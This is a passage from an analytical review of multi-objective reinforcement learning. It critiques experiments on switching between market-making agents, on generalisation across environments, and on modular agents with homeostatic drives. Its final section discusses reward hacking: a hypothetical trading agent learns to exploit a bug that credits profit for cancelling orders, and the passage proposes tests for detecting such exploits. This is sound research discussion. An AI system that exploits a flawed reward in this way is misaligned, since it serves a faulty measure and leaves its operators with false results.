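Fernández Vicente tested M3ORL in a changing market in a later chapter of his thesis. He trained four market makers, each against a different number of competing M3ORL agents (zero, one, five or seven). All four weighted profit at 0.9 and inventory at 0.1. He then tested them as the number of competitors changed from 0 to 5, 1, 7, 1, 7, 5 and back to 0, with 50 two-hour sessions at each stage.

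His method for switching between the four agents is called POW-dTS, short for policy weighting through discounted Thompson sampling. It repeats three steps:

1. Each agent trades for a short trial period, and the program notes which one earns the most reward.
2. The program predicts a winner by drawing a random number for each agent, with higher numbers more likely for agents that have a better record. It then updates the records according to whether the prediction was right, and discounts older results so that recent ones count for more.
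3. It divides the next trading period into blocks, one per agent, and gives longer blocks to agents with better records.

For example, if the four agents' shares were 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, they would trade for 300, 225, 150 and 75 of the next 750 steps.

In the results, value is relative to the opening cash, and inventory is the average absolute position. Each row is the average of five runs.

| Method | Reward | Value | Inventory |
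|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, trained without competitors | 3,240 ± 114 | 1.14 | 323 |
| The same agent, retrained as it trades (best version) | 3,823 ± 292 | 1.17 | 414 |
| Four agents, random choice at every step | 3,374 ± 41 | 1.15 | 459 |
| Four agents, random blocks | 4,170 ± 166 | 1.18 | 453 |
| POW-dTS, lowest-scoring of four settings | 4,354 ± 391 | 1.19 | 483 |
| POW-dTS, best of four settings | 4,747 ± 441 | 1.21 | 448 |
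| Best agent for each stage, known in advance | 5,254 ± 100 | 1.22 | 450 |

POW-dTS earned clearly more than a single agent, though it also held about 39% more inventory. Most of the gain came from having four agents and letting each trade for a while. Switching among them in random blocks, regardless of results, provided 930 of the 1,507 points by which the best version of POW-dTS beat the single agent. Random switching at every step hardly helped, probably because an agent can't carry out a plan if another takes over immediately.

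The evidence that learned shares are better than random ones is weaker. The best setting beat random blocks by 577 points, but the lowest-scoring one beat them by only 184, which is well within the variation between runs. The printed algorithm also adds a failure to the winning agent's record when the program had predicted a different winner. This may be a mistake in the printed version, since it would make more sense to record the failure against the agent that the program had wrongly picked.

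Retraining the single agent was a reasonable alternative, but its results depended heavily on the settings. At a learning rate of 0.1, the agent lost much of what it had learned, and its reward fell to 1,923. The best version, which protects the network parameters that mattered most in earlier training, got a reward of 3,823 at one protection strength but 3,120 when that strength was ten times as high.

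The single agent also trained for only 150 sessions, all without competitors, while the four agents together trained for 750 sessions, covering every kind of market in the test. Fernández Vicente argues that POW-dTS can adapt to unfamiliar conditions by combining familiar policies. That is plausible, but a test with three or ten competitors would have been better evidence.

The experiment doesn't show that separate objectives helped. All four agents used M3ORL, and the program chose between them by total reward alone. It could switch between four ordinary agents in the same way. To find out whether separation adds anything, Fernández Vicente would have to train four agents on the weighted reward and test them on the same sequence. He also kept the weight at 0.9 throughout, so the experiment doesn't show whether a desk could respond to stronger competition by changing the weight.

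### New environments for robots and games

Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025), in *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight multi-objective algorithms in six kinds of environment. After every training episode, they changed features such as gravity, friction or the layout of a maze. They then compared each agent's Pareto front in a test environment with an estimate of the best possible front there, which can come from specialists trained only in that environment. After rescaling the objectives, they divided the hypervolume of the agent's front by that of the reference front, so hypervolumes of 0.3 and 0.6 give a score of 0.5.

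| Environment | Best algorithm's score |
|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | 0.66 |
| Hopper | 0.56 |
| Humanoid | 0.41 |
| Maze with lava | 0.37 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.28 |
| Super Mario | 0.07 |

Separating objectives doesn't by itself make an agent adaptable. Teoh and colleagues left one Super Mario stage out of training, and their agents earned negligible scores on it, even though it looked like a mixture of stages the agents had seen.

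Some multi-objective methods keep an archive of undominated policies, which can be a weakness when conditions change. Suppose one trading policy earns a profit of 10 with an inventory of 2 in a calm market. Another earns 3 with an inventory of 4 in a volatile market, where no other policy does as well. An archive that ignores which market each result came from will discard the second policy as dominated, and the desk won't have it when prices become volatile. Teoh and colleagues warn that such an archive fills up with policies for easy environments.

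They also make the stronger claim that a single reward is not enough for an agent to generalise. The usual reward for the Hopper combines forward speed, a small penalty for control effort and a bonus for not falling. They trained an ordinary soft actor-critic (SAC) agent on this reward and compared it with policies from the multi-objective agents' fronts. Several multi-objective algorithms beat SAC by a wide margin on SAC's own reward in six test environments. The best policies leaned forward on normal ground but stayed upright on a slippery floor, while SAC behaved much the same everywhere and fell in the harder environments.

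The result is striking, but it doesn't show that the reward was the problem. Teoh and colleagues picked the highest-scoring multi-objective policy for each test environment after seeing the results. They gave SAC the same number of attempts, but repeating one policy mostly gives it more chances to be lucky, whereas a front contains policies that move in different ways. The multi-objective agents also had an extra objective for torso height, which is useful information on a slippery floor.

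No policy can score higher on SAC's reward than the best policy for that reward. All the agents saw their two previous states and actions, which should help them work out how slippery the floor is. An agent trained on the single reward could therefore have learned to lean forward on one floor and stand upright on another. SAC failed to learn this, and a varied set of policies may be a good way around the problem. A fairer comparison would train several SAC agents on different weighted sums that include torso height, then choose among them in the same way.

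Someone also has to choose a policy before knowing how well each one will do. A trading desk could use short trials, as POW-dTS does, and accept some losses from agents poorly suited to the market. A walking robot, however, might fall over during such a trial.

### One learner for each need

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) come closer to testing separation itself in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*. Their agent moves around a grid and has to keep four internal levels, such as food and water, near a target of 5. Each level falls a little at every step, and the four resources are in different places, so the agent has to keep travelling between them.

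One version used a single DQN rewarded for reducing the overall deviation from the targets. The other had four DQNs, each with a reward for one level, and chose the action with the highest total value. Each version received the same information and had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters. Dulberg and colleagues chose the discount factor that worked best for the single network and used it for both, so the tuning didn't favour separation.

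The single network needed a well-chosen period of random exploration at the start. The four networks did as well as the best single ones, or better, with almost no random exploration. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that pursuing one need provides exploration for the others, because when the agent goes to find water, the network for food learns about places the agent would not have visited in search of food.

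Halfway through the 30,000 steps, they fixed the fourth level at 20, far above anything the agent had experienced, and watched the other three. Over 50 runs, the agent with four networks kept those three steady. The single network let them drift and showed no clear recovery. (Dulberg and colleagues present this result as curves, without figures for the size of the difference.)

The two versions didn't have quite the same goal, however, and the difference matters most after the change. If dᵢ is the distance of level i from its target, the rewards are:

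- Single network: the decrease in √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴)
- Separate network for level i: the decrease in dᵢ²

Suppose the first level moves from 2 away from its target to 1 away, while the others stay on target. Both formulas give a reward of 4 − 1 = 3. Now suppose the fourth level is stuck at 20, which is 15 away from its target. The network for the first level still receives 3 for the same improvement, but the single network receives only about 0.03, because the fourth level dominates the sum under the square root.

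Fixing one level therefore made the single network's reward for managing the other levels about 90 times smaller. That alone could explain much of the network's failure to recover. A controlled test would use a single reward equal to the total decrease in the squared distances, which would have stayed at 3. The exploration result is harder to explain this way, although the goals also differed in that experiment.

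A follow-up by the same four researchers, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), connects the benefits of such modular agents to the old idea that a person consists of several selves. A review, *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), describes the follow-up's design as independent sub-agents that each learn to meet one need and compete over the next action.

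### Exploiting a flawed reward

The agent with the stuck level resembles a trading system with a broken data feed. If one reward freezes, separate learners can limit the damage to the objective that reward measures, although a single reward that sums the objectives can do the same. A fault that raises the reward is more dangerous, and none of the experiments above includes one.

Suppose a software error credits a market maker with $50 of profit whenever it cancels an order. The profit network learns to assign a high value to cancelling, and the inventory network assigns no penalty because cancelling adds no stock. If the agent chooses actions by a weighted sum of the two values, it favors cancelling as strongly as an agent trained on the combined reward. A separate profit figure makes the error easier to trace, but only if someone compares it with the cash in the account. Capping the profit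 objective would limit how much the agent gains from the error.

Having several policies can make the problem worse if a program uses the same faulty measure to choose between them. POW-dTS, for example, would tend to give more trading time to whichever of its four agents had learned to exploit the error.

The flawed rewards that Pan and colleagues built for traffic, COVID and blood glucose would suit a controlled test. Researchers could train one agent on each flawed reward and another on its separate components, keeping the weights, network size and amount of training the same, and score both on the true reward. The linear identity implies that any difference would have to come from how easily the agents learn. The researchers could then show people how a range of policies score on each component and record how often they notice the exploit before choosing a policy.
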